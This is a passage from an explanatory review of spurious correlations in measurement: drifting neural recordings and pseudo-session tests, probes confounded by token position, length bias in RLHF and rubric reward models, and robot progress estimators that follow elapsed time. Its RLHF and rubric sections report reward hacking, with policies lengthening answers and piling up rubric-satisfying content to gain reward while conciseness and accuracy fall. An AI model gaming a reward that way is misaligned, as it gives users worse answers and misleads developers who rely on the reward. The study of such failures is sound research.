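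They argue that this last test is too strict for their experiments. Every session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side switched at each new block, so action values in different sessions tended to rise and fall together or in exact opposition. A true value neuron would also correlate with values from the wrong sessions, and the test might miss it, so they prefer the tests that scramble the neural data.

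But those tests can also give false positives. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated neurons whose rates shifted at random times, and found that scrambling the waves gave far too many. A scrambled series always ends close to where it started, while a drifting recording usually doesn't, so the scrambled versions predict behaviour less well than the original, even when the original is unrelated to the behaviour. Harris also found false positives after removing each series' dependence on its previous value, because this cannot correct for abrupt changes, such as a neuron disappearing from the recording halfway through. The simulated neurons that Shin and colleagues used to check their methods had no such changes, so their 5% error rate may be too low for real recordings.

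The striatum probably carries some value-related signal, since one was detected even with the test that Shin and colleagues consider too strict. It is still uncertain how many neurons carry this signal and whether it represents action values. Many of the neurons they identified also followed the sum of the two action values, which measures how good the situation is overall, or the difference, which is closely tied to policy. At most 23% of the action-value neurons in any area followed action values alone. The reply therefore addresses the problem of drift better than the problem of confusing value with policy.

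### Pseudo-sessions

The most reliable test in Harris's simulations works only if the experimenter generated one of the two series at random. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) used it on recordings of more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice. On each trial, a visual pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The pattern was equally likely to appear on either side for the first 90 trials. After that, trials came in blocks of 20 to 100, in which the pattern had an 80% chance of appearing on one side. The stimulus therefore changed slowly, and so did the recordings, partly because the probes moved in the brain.

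The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose the electrode loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, and these happened to be a left block. A standard test would find a strong link between the neuron's firing and left blocks, though there is none. Meshulam and colleagues guarded against this kind of error as follows:

1. Train a decoder to predict the side of the stimulus from the recorded activity, and measure its accuracy.
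2. Generate a new sequence of stimuli with the same random process that the experiment used. This is a *pseudo-session*.
3. Keep the neural recording unchanged, retrain the decoder to predict the new sequence from it, and measure its accuracy again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, typically 200 times.
5. See where the real accuracy falls among the pseudo-session accuracies. If only 1% of them are as high, the p-value is 0.01.

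The mouse never saw the pseudo-session stimuli, so any above-chance accuracy in predicting them must be coincidence, including slow drift that happens to line up with a block. The test requires no assumption about how neurons drift. The lost neuron's activity would also predict many pseudo-sessions that begin with a long run on one side, so its score on the real session would not look unusual.

A mouse's choices and rewards are harder to handle because no experimenter generated them. Meshulam and colleagues fitted a model of each mouse's decisions and ran it on pseudo-session stimuli to produce artificial choices. They had no good model of wheel movements, so they borrowed segments from other mice. These comparisons are only as reliable as the model or the match between sessions. Action values present the same difficulty because they depend on what the animal chose. *Conditional Randomization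 Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes a way to keep the test exact when the stimuli depend on the animal's earlier actions.

### Probes that may follow token position

Researchers now look for similar signals inside language models. For each token, a word or piece of a word, a language model computes a long list of numbers called its *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a linear model trained to predict a quantity from the hidden state without changing the language model. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons" found with linear probes, which are single entries in the hidden state that carry information about the expected final reward. This is the closest parallel to the work on the striatum.

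Token position can mislead a probe in a different way from drift. A chance match between drifting series will usually disappear in new data, but position rises by one with every token in every answer, so a probe that relies on it will work just as well on new answers. A value probe is less exposed to this problem, because the chance that an answer will turn out right need not rise as the answer goes on. But if long answers are wrong more often, the probe could use a late position to predict failure.

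The risk of mistaking slow drift for a real signal is greatest with progress estimates. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the reasoning that three small models wrote for about 25,000 maths questions. They labelled each token with the fraction of the reasoning written so far, in ten equal bins. The probes chose the right bin about 30% of the time, against 10% for guessing. For one model, accuracy fell from 31% to 13% on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens, which would be expected if the probe relied partly on typical lengths.

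Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also compared the probes with simple estimates that do not use the content. For the same model, dividing the current position by the dataset's average length gave a mean error of 18.5 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for the best probe. The probe was more accurate, but most of its accuracy was available from position alone, so they do not treat their result as conclusive evidence that the models track meaningful progress. Their labels could not settle the question because, like elapsed-time labels for robot videos, they do not depend on the content.

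Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, asked the narrower question of whether hidden states carry information about how many tokens remain. They mainly compared their probe with a countdown, which estimates the total length from the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. A probe that used only the prompt and the position could do no better than a good countdown. Their probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, came within a token of it in two and did worse in five. On grade-school maths with one Llama model, the probe's average error was 37 tokens and the countdown's was 44.

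The probe's estimate also rose by 73 tokens on average when one model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was reconsidering. At comparable positions elsewhere, the estimate fell by 0.7 tokens. Position cannot explain a sudden rise, but the probe may have learned that more text tends to follow "Wait". Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether the language model uses the estimate. Even a good estimate of remaining length would not show that the answer is getting closer to being right.

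Some researchers try to remove the effect of position before looking for other signals. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares hidden states from fast and slow reasoning, and cuts the two texts to about the same length so that position cancels out. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) instead includes current length among the inputs to a classifier that detects when reasoning has gone out of control. The paper therefore checks whether length was driving the result, and finds that the classifier could detect trouble while the text was still within the normal range of lengths, which a rule based on length alone would not do.

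The most direct control comes from *ROM* (2026), which looks for the point where a model has solved a problem and starts to reason redundantly. *ROM* trained a probe to tell apart the 20 tokens before and after this point in 61 answers to maths problems. A classifier that knew only the position did no better than chance. Matching the tokens for position, or removing whatever position could predict, left the hidden states about as easy to separate. Word choice explained some of the difference, but the probe was still 85% accurate after that was removed too. The probe therefore detects a real change in the reasoning here, although the evidence comes from a small set of answers by a single model.

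## How much of a language model's reward is paid for length?

In RLHF, a preference for longer answers can enter through the comparisons people make, the reward model that developers fit to those comparisons, and the policy they then train. This preference usually grows from each stage to the next. In one standard dataset of summaries, the preferred summaries are about 8% longer than the rejected ones, but policies trained on these comparisons write summaries twice as long as they did before. It is hard to say whether the extra length is a fault, because longer answers often contain more of what the reader asked for.

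### How a slight tilt becomes a weight on length

Suppose a reward model scores an answer of $\ell$ tokens as

$$r = w\ell + q$$

where $w$ is the number of points per token and $q$ is everything else the model has learned to score. For each comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the length of the chosen answer minus the length of the rejected one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model currently gives to the rater's choice. The slope of the log-likelihood of the raters' choices with respect to $w$ is

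$$\sum_i d_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

Before training, every $p_i$ is ½, so this sum is half the total of the length differences. If the chosen answers are longer on average, the sum is positive and training pushes $w$ above zero.

The factor $1 - p_i$ matters later in training, because comparisons that the model already predicts well hardly count. Suppose raters chose longer answers only because they were more thorough. If the model learns to recognise thoroughness, $q$ will explain those choices and $w$ can fall back to zero. If that is too hard to learn, length remains the best substitute. The weight on length therefore depends on both the tilt toward longer answers in the data and what else the reward model learns.

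*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of the problem, examined length at all three stages. The study used three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, for example after being told to make one unhelpful.

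| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

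The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot produce them. WebGPT had the smallest bias towards longer answers but the strongest correlation between reward and length. Its reward model probably relied on length because it had learned little else. It was the least accurate of the reward models, only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

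Singhal and colleagues found further signs that reward models favor length when they tracked how the models scored each training comparison. For most comparisons, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero. When a model confidently picked the right answer, it was usually the longer one. Its confident mistakes were mostly cases where raters had preferred the shorter answer. Balancing the data did not always help. After they balanced the RLCD dataset so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

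### Reward gains at equal length

The last row of the table comes from the next stage, in which Singhal and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm at the time. They started from 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learned from example answers. To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training:

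$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, counting both policies, and $N$ is the total. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 points within length bands, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

The WebGPT figure is imprecise because few answers from before training were as long as those from after. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which kept answer lengths before and after training closer together. The share of the reward gain that remained among answers of equal length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack may be an exception because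 its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

### A reward for length alone

If a policy gains most of its reward through length, a reward that measures nothing else might work almost as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with the formula

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

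which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens and falls steadily on either side. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all above the starting averages. The formula ignores what the answer says. They then had a panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compare the resulting answers with those of the starting policy. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won, with the average length of its answers.

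| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257 tokens) | 63% (94 tokens) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

By this measure, the learned reward models were barely better than a token count. A 58% win rate after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned what people value.

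The experiment doesn't show that the annotators simply rewarded length, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on the length-only reward, but it won far fewer comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy explains the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under that policy, so the model can reach the target length with a smaller penalty by writing more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the answers became longer, but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A reward for length can therefore improve answers indirectly, as long as something else discourages padding.

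### How optimisation enlarges the preference

Preference data can show that longer answers tend to win without showing at what length they stop winning. The earlier formula for the best policy, with its factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, makes the consequence clear. Suppose the lengths of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, and the reward adds $w$ points per token. The average length then rises by

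$$\frac{w\,s^2}{\beta}$$

A rough calculation suggests that even a mild preference for longer summaries can make them much longer. In the TL;DR dataset, where people compared short summaries of Reddit posts, the preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2, with standard deviations of about 14. If a reward model used only length, and the lengths in each pair were independent, the best-fitting $w$ would be about 0.014 points per token. A summary 20 tokens longer than its rival would then win about 57% of the time. But the average length would rise from 37 tokens to about 63 with $\beta = 0.1$, and to about 89 with $\beta = 0.05$.

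Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons therefore cannot show how much a policy trained on it will lengthen its answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a policy on TL;DR with the average score of five reward models that differed only in the random choices made during their training. All five favoured longer summaries, so averaging did not cancel their mistakes as the researchers had hoped, and the policy's summaries doubled in length. The policy had moved to lengths that are rare in the preference data, where all five models extrapolated the same way.

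The same experiments show that a policy can exaggerate a feature even when the data shows no clear preference for it. In a dataset of conversations with an assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training about half of the policy's answers were. The direction of a length effect depends on what the reward model has learned to score. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a reward for factual accuracy, summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a short, vague summary has less to get wrong. Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.3 between length and reward in a model trained to score harmlessness, perhaps because a brief refusal is often harmless.

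### Length growth without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a reward model first. It still has an implicit reward, which compares $p$, the probability that the trained policy gives to an answer, with $p_{\text{start}}$, the probability that the starting policy gives to it:

$$r = \beta\,(\log p - \log p_{\text{start}})$$

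Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that answers grew longer even without a reward model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, where preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer, as the formula for the average shift predicts. In one run on the conversations, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked at that point, but length kept growing.

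Park and colleagues also checked how the implicit reward related to length. The correlation was weak or absent for answers in the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward for answers written by the trained policy. Testing only on the preference data would therefore have revealed little of the problem.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO objective is itself sensitive to length. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms to the implicit reward.

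All of these experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, with datasets and judges from the same period. They established that length growth can happen and how, but their percentages do not describe current reward models.

### Length in newer reward models

In maths, some newer reward models instead tend to give longer solutions lower scores. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained reward models on solutions to maths problems, grouped the preferred solutions by length, and averaged each model's scores within each group. A standard reward model and two earlier alternatives showed this tendency, and their scores varied considerably with length. The paper's own model, CausalRM, is designed to separate the features that make an answer good from irrelevant ones. Its average scores hardly changed with length,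 with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the groups.

Some current reward models appear to score verbose answers lower, as Fein and colleagues also found with their rewritten maths answers. Yang and colleagues' comparison is less conclusive than this test, because the longer solutions in their data may belong to harder problems. A reward model might give these solutions lower scores because it estimates a lower chance that they are correct. Scores for different prompts are also not directly comparable, so a flat line across length groups is weaker evidence than a comparison of solutions to the same problem.

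### Rubrics and the reward for including things

Many developers now train on rubrics instead of a single overall score. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as whether an answer about a disease names at least three symptoms. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The formula can encourage long answers even though it has no term for length, because an extra sentence raises the reward if it meets another criterion and usually doesn't lower it otherwise.

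In a sample of almost 13,000 rubric criteria, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that those rewarding an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics like these with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met more of the criteria for including content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

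Several strong language models then compared the trained policy's answers to medical questions with those of the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The judges were told to rate conciseness and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so they were not neutral about length. The result shows that the rubric left out things a reader could reasonably care about, but other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

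Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated correlations across eight stages of training, after subtracting each prompt's average to remove differences between prompts. Length had a correlation of 0.525 with success on the criteria for including content and almost exactly zero with success on the criteria for avoiding faults. Both length and inclusion rose during training, so some of the 0.525 could come from their shared trend, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. As answers met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more incorrect claims because they made more claims overall, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect did not change.

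In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers also kept getting longer when the rubric reward had no length penalty, without a matching gain in correctness. When training rewarded only the outcome, answers shrank to almost nothing.

Training on rubrics does not always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training a model on rubrics for health questions shortened its average answer from 683 tokens to 364. Training on rubrics written by people reduced it to 425. The choice of criteria probably matters more than whether a rubric is used. *Health-SCORE* acknowledges that shorter answers do not rule out other shortcuts, such as templated phrasing.

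Length may also be a symptom of a different problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines policies that score well on rubrics but give less appropriate answers, and concludes that "length is the vehicle, not the cause." A version whose answers were 42% shorter was no more appropriate. Fine-tuning the model on example answers from the same dataset made it more appropriate than it had been before training. Its answers became less appropriate only when training used the sum of the rubric's criteria as the reward. A limit on length would not remove the incentive to meet as many criteria as possible, because a policy can do that in short answers or long ones.

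### When extra length carries information

Readers may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that much of the apparent preference for length is really a preference for information. They divide an answer's quality, as a judge sees it, into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

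Here $x$ is the prompt and $z$ is the answer. *Desirability*, $D$, covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. *Information mass*, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not predict from the prompt.

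To separate the effect of length from that of information, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Repeating an answer three times in a row added length but no information, and the repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did worse than the originals. When the researchers asked for more detail without changing anything else, the detailed answers beat the originals, which beat concise ones. If GPT-4 had simply rewarded length, the repeated and padded answers should have done well too.

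These results rule out a crude preference for more tokens, but not a subtler bias towards length. A judge could reject an answer pasted three times, which is obviously defective, and still favour ordinary wordiness. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, because an irrelevant sentence can be hard to predict. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 was supposed to represent human preferences but favoured extra information that people did not. The question was whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 favoured a long discussion of context and nuance, while people preferred a much shorter answer.

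Their comparisons at equal length suggest that part of the benefit comes from better answers, not just longer ones. They looked at Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The DPO versions still improved when the judge compared answers of similar length, but by less than on the ordinary benchmark.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people always prefer longer answers. They also argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring the legitimate influence of length. On their view, the right weight on length depends on the prompt, as with the earlier requests for a full derivation and for a date.

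The loss of accuracy shows that length helps predict what raters choose, but not that their choices were right. If raters favour long answers out of haste, a reward model without that bias will disagree with them more often. Length may also be less necessary for accuracy than the correlations suggest. Singhal and colleagues added training examples in which the reward model had to score an answer to the right question above an answer to a different question. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. At least half of the original correlation was therefore not needed to predict what the raters preferred.

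### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

Suppose that a reward model's score is $r = w\ell + q$, as before, and that the quality of the content tends to rise with length:

$$q = a\ell + e$$

where $e$ is the part of quality unrelated to length. Plotting reward against length then gives a slope of $w + a$. This is the confounding described earlier. The slope is the same whenever the sum is the same, so it cannot distinguish a reward model that pays for length directly from one with $w = 0$ that pays only for content.

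In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language models graded answers against rubrics. Every grader tended to give higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But the answers came from two families of models, one averaging about 520 characters per answer and the other 230. Their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. If the graders had rewarded length itself, the longer family should have scored higher. The paper's explanation is that, within a question, answers that cover more of the rubric are both longer and better.

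The equal averages do not completely rule out a bonus for length. The two families differ in more than length, so a small bonus could have made up for slightly worse content in the longer answers. The high correlation within questions still does not prove that there is such a bonus.

Combining different prompts can mislead in another way. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, across all their prompts, answers that met more of the rubric seemed to contain no more incorrect claims, or even fewer, because hard prompts produced both low rubric scores and more errors. Within each prompt, incorrect claims rose along with rubric scores during training. A correlation between reward and length can change sign for the same reason, for example if hard questions call for long answers that the reward model scores poorly.

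The size of a correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in length. Suppose the reward per token, $w$, is fixed and length accounts for 8% of the variation in reward. If the standard deviation of length doubles and nothing else changes, length will account for about 26%. This may explain part of the contrast that Park and colleagues found between the preference data and the trained policy's answers. The higher figure for the policy's answers still matters for training, since those are the answers the policy writes, but it does not by itself show that the reward per token increased.

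The same caution applies to Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT result. About 98% of the gain in reward came with longer answers, but some of that gain may have been for the content the longer answers added, so the figure is closer to an upper bound on the reward for length itself than to an estimate of it.

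## Do robot progress models measure the task or the clock?

Most robot progress models measure some of both the task and elapsed time. They are usually trained to predict what fraction of a demonstration video has elapsed, and the usual test gives a high score to any output that rises with time. Models built this way can still rank finished attempts well, but they often miss the moment when a robot drops something or undoes its own work.

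### Labels that come from the clock

The label $t/T$, where $t$ is the frame's number and $T$ is the number of frames, can be computed for any successful video without human annotation. But it counts every second as equal progress. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to plug in a cable, spending 10 seconds lining up the plug and 1 second pushing it in. The label counts lining up the plug as half of the task and pushing it in as a twentieth. The label also keeps rising when work comes undone, as with the wrinkled cloth described earlier.

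An estimator trained on these labels need not become a clock. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average label among frames that look the same to the model:

$$\hat p = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t}{T} \,\middle|\, \text{what the model sees}\right]$$

A model that sees only the current image has to learn which scenes come early and which come late, and that is close to learning what progress looks like. But if the input also reveals how long the episode has run, the model can reach a low error on successful demonstrations either by learning this or by tracking elapsed time and largely ignoring the scene.

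Models that see one image at a time have their own weakness, because they can't distinguish moments that look identical. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot hand that reaches for a drawer and later draws back through the same position. The first moment is four steps from the end and the second is one step from it, so the model will predict the average, 2.5 steps, and be wrong both times. A short window of recent frames would solve this. The whole history would too, but its length would reveal how much time has passed.

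### What a policy earns from a pure clock

Suppose an estimator has learned only to track elapsed time. The length of a new episode isn't known in advance, so the estimator predicts $p_t = t/T$, where $T$ is the typical length of a demonstration. Developers often reward each step with the change in estimated progress, $p_{t+1} - p_t$. For this estimator, the change is always $1/T$ whatever the robot does, as it was for the raw label. Reinforcement learning compares the reward for an action with the rewards other actions would have received. Here those rewards are all equal, so the policy learns nothing from them.

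*Event2Reward* adds progress to the task's own reward in a slightly different form, called *potential-based shaping*:

$$r_t^{\text{shaped}} = r_t^{\text{env}} + \beta\,[\gamma\, p_{t+1} - p_t]$$

Here $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the task's own reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping terms cancel in pairs and leave only the ends:

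$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\, p_{t+1} - p_t] = \gamma^N p_N - p_0$$

*Event2Reward* sets $p$ to zero in states that end the task, and a clock also starts at zero, so an episode that reaches such a state earns no extra reward overall. A clock used this way cannot change which policy is best. Neither can an estimator that is wrong in other ways, provided that it scores the starting scene consistently. The main harm from a bad estimator is therefore slower learning. If it rewards the robot for a step that undid its work, it pushes the policy in the wrong direction until the task's own reward corrects the mistake, which may take hours on a real robot.

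*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the progress estimate itself, rather than its change, as the reward at every step, and adds a bonus for success. If the estimate tracked only elapsed time, later steps would earn more reward than earlier ones, so an episode would earn more just for being longer.

### Frames in order and frames shuffled

An early attempt to estimate progress without time labels also produced estimates that tended to follow elapsed time. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text and had no robot training, to estimate how complete a task was in each of 30 frames from a robot video. When the frames were in chronological order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, regardless of how well the robot did. Ma and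 colleagues suggest that such models learn from ordered videos during training, so the order becomes a cue.

Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the video frames so that a frame's place in the list carries no information about when it happened, and the model has to judge it by its content. GVL still tells the model which frame came first, because many videos look just as plausible backwards. Without knowing the first frame, the model could not tell whether a robot was opening a drawer or closing it.

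Ma and colleagues introduced *Value-Order Correlation* (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's predicted values and the chronological order of a video's frames. VOC is 1 if the values rise throughout the video and −1 if they fall throughout.

GVL was tested on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 1,000 episodes per task from a policy that succeeded about half the time. When the frames were shuffled, successful episodes tended to have higher VOC than failed ones, and counting an episode as a success when its VOC was above 0.5 was correct 71% of the time. When the frames were in order, successes and failures had nearly the same distribution of VOC, so the predictions were of little use for telling them apart.

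### Why VOC rewards the shortcut

Ma and colleagues reasoned that progress rises throughout an expert demonstration, so a good model's predictions should rise too. But rising predictions don't show that a model is good, because any output that always increases has a VOC of exactly 1, whatever the video shows.

Shuffling the frames protected the original metric from this problem, because a model could score well only by recovering their order from their content. Later studies apply VOC to models that receive the frames in order, where a model that outputs only elapsed time gets a perfect score.

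VOC has limits even when the frames are shuffled. Ma and colleagues note that it suits tasks whose frames have one natural order, and wiping and stirring may not have one. A low VOC can also reflect poor footage. Episodes from DROID, a large collection of household robot recordings, had an average VOC of −0.01, and in many of the low-scoring episodes the camera angle hid the robot's motion or the objects.

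### A benchmark where time and task come apart

Liang and colleagues built their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when each task condition was met or lost and when attempts failed. A program then turned these marks into a task-state score that can fall as well as rise. Four groups of videos, which they call contrast suites, separate the task from cues that usually accompany it.

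| Suite | Example | What a good evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that has the required effect |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Persistence/Reversal | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the achievement is lost |
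| Visibility | The camera misses the decisive moment | Abstain or express more uncertainty |

The study tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose models that accept images, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. For most evaluators, the main test checks whether the output moves in the right direction from one second to the next. The task state changed in 17,381 of these one-second steps, including 1,702 in which it fell.

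Because 90% of the changes are rises, a predictor that always answers "rising" is 90% accurate and useless for noticing setbacks. Liang and colleagues therefore measure falls separately. *Precision*, $P$, is the share of predicted falls that were real, and *recall*, $R$, is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. *Falling F1* combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It is high only when both are high. If the output does not change, the evaluator has missed the fall.

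The table gives results for nine predictors. RoboReward scores an execution from 1 to 5, and PRIMO-R1 generates written reasoning before estimating progress. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are larger specialised models, Robometer was trained partly on comparisons between attempts, and RynnValue predicts the seconds left. The two general-purpose models were given each video's frames in order. The last column, Kendall's $\tau_a$, measures how well the final scores rank attempts at the same task by actual completion, with 0 meaning no agreement.

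| | VOC on successful videos | Falling F1 | Ranking of finished attempts ($\tau_a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-only control | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.314 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.154 | 0.285 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.236 | 0.390 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.572 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 | 0.646 |
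| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.695 |

The *time-only control* does not use the video and outputs only the fraction of time elapsed. It scores higher than every evaluator on VOC, but it never predicts a drop in progress and gives every attempt the same final score.

RoboReward has one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models and the lowest falling F1. It detected 4.4% of the falls, and about a fifth of the falls it predicted were real. This is partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its output stayed the same in 73% of the steps. The output rises in jumps rather than steadily over time, and it rarely falls.

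VOC is still somewhat useful for comparing the seven general-purpose models, among which those with higher VOC also tended to have higher falling F1 (rank correlation 0.71). Among the specialised models the correlation was only 0.38, so VOC is a poor guide for choosing between them.

### How closely do the scores follow time?

Liang and colleagues also compared each evaluator's output with elapsed time and the task state, using 131 executions that lost progress or ended incomplete. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the output correlated more with time than with the task state on most of these executions. Robometer's output correlated more with time on 75% of the executions, and GPT-6.1 Sol's did on 39%.

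The finding is weaker than it sounds, because the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator. A correlation over a whole video poorly separates elapsed time from task state, as in the earlier example of a robot that achieved nothing in the first half of an episode.

More direct evidence comes from 22 videos in which the camera never showed the task. Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, another reasoning model, still predicted rising progress in 60–66% of the steps where the hidden task state changed. They may have been following time or other visible motion. Six of the seven general-purpose models also predicted rises in most steps when they compared two frames at a time, but their instructions allowed only a rise or a fall. When they saw the whole video and could leave the score unchanged, they predicted rises in at most 7% of the steps.

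A model that only tracked elapsed time would never predict a fall in progress, but most specialised models predict too many falls. The median specialised model predicted one in a quarter of the steps where the task state rose. General-purpose models that saw the whole video predicted falls too rarely. When GPT-6.1 Sol predicted a fall, it was right 74% of the time, but it detected only 24% of the real falls.

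The cause of a fall also matters. About half of the falls marked the end of a failed attempt, and another 41% followed a drop or a failed release. Only 66, from seven executions, came from losing something the robot had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these 66, and RoboReward detected none. In the bookshelf execution, the scores of five of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted dropped to nearly zero when the shelf fell, while those of PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before.

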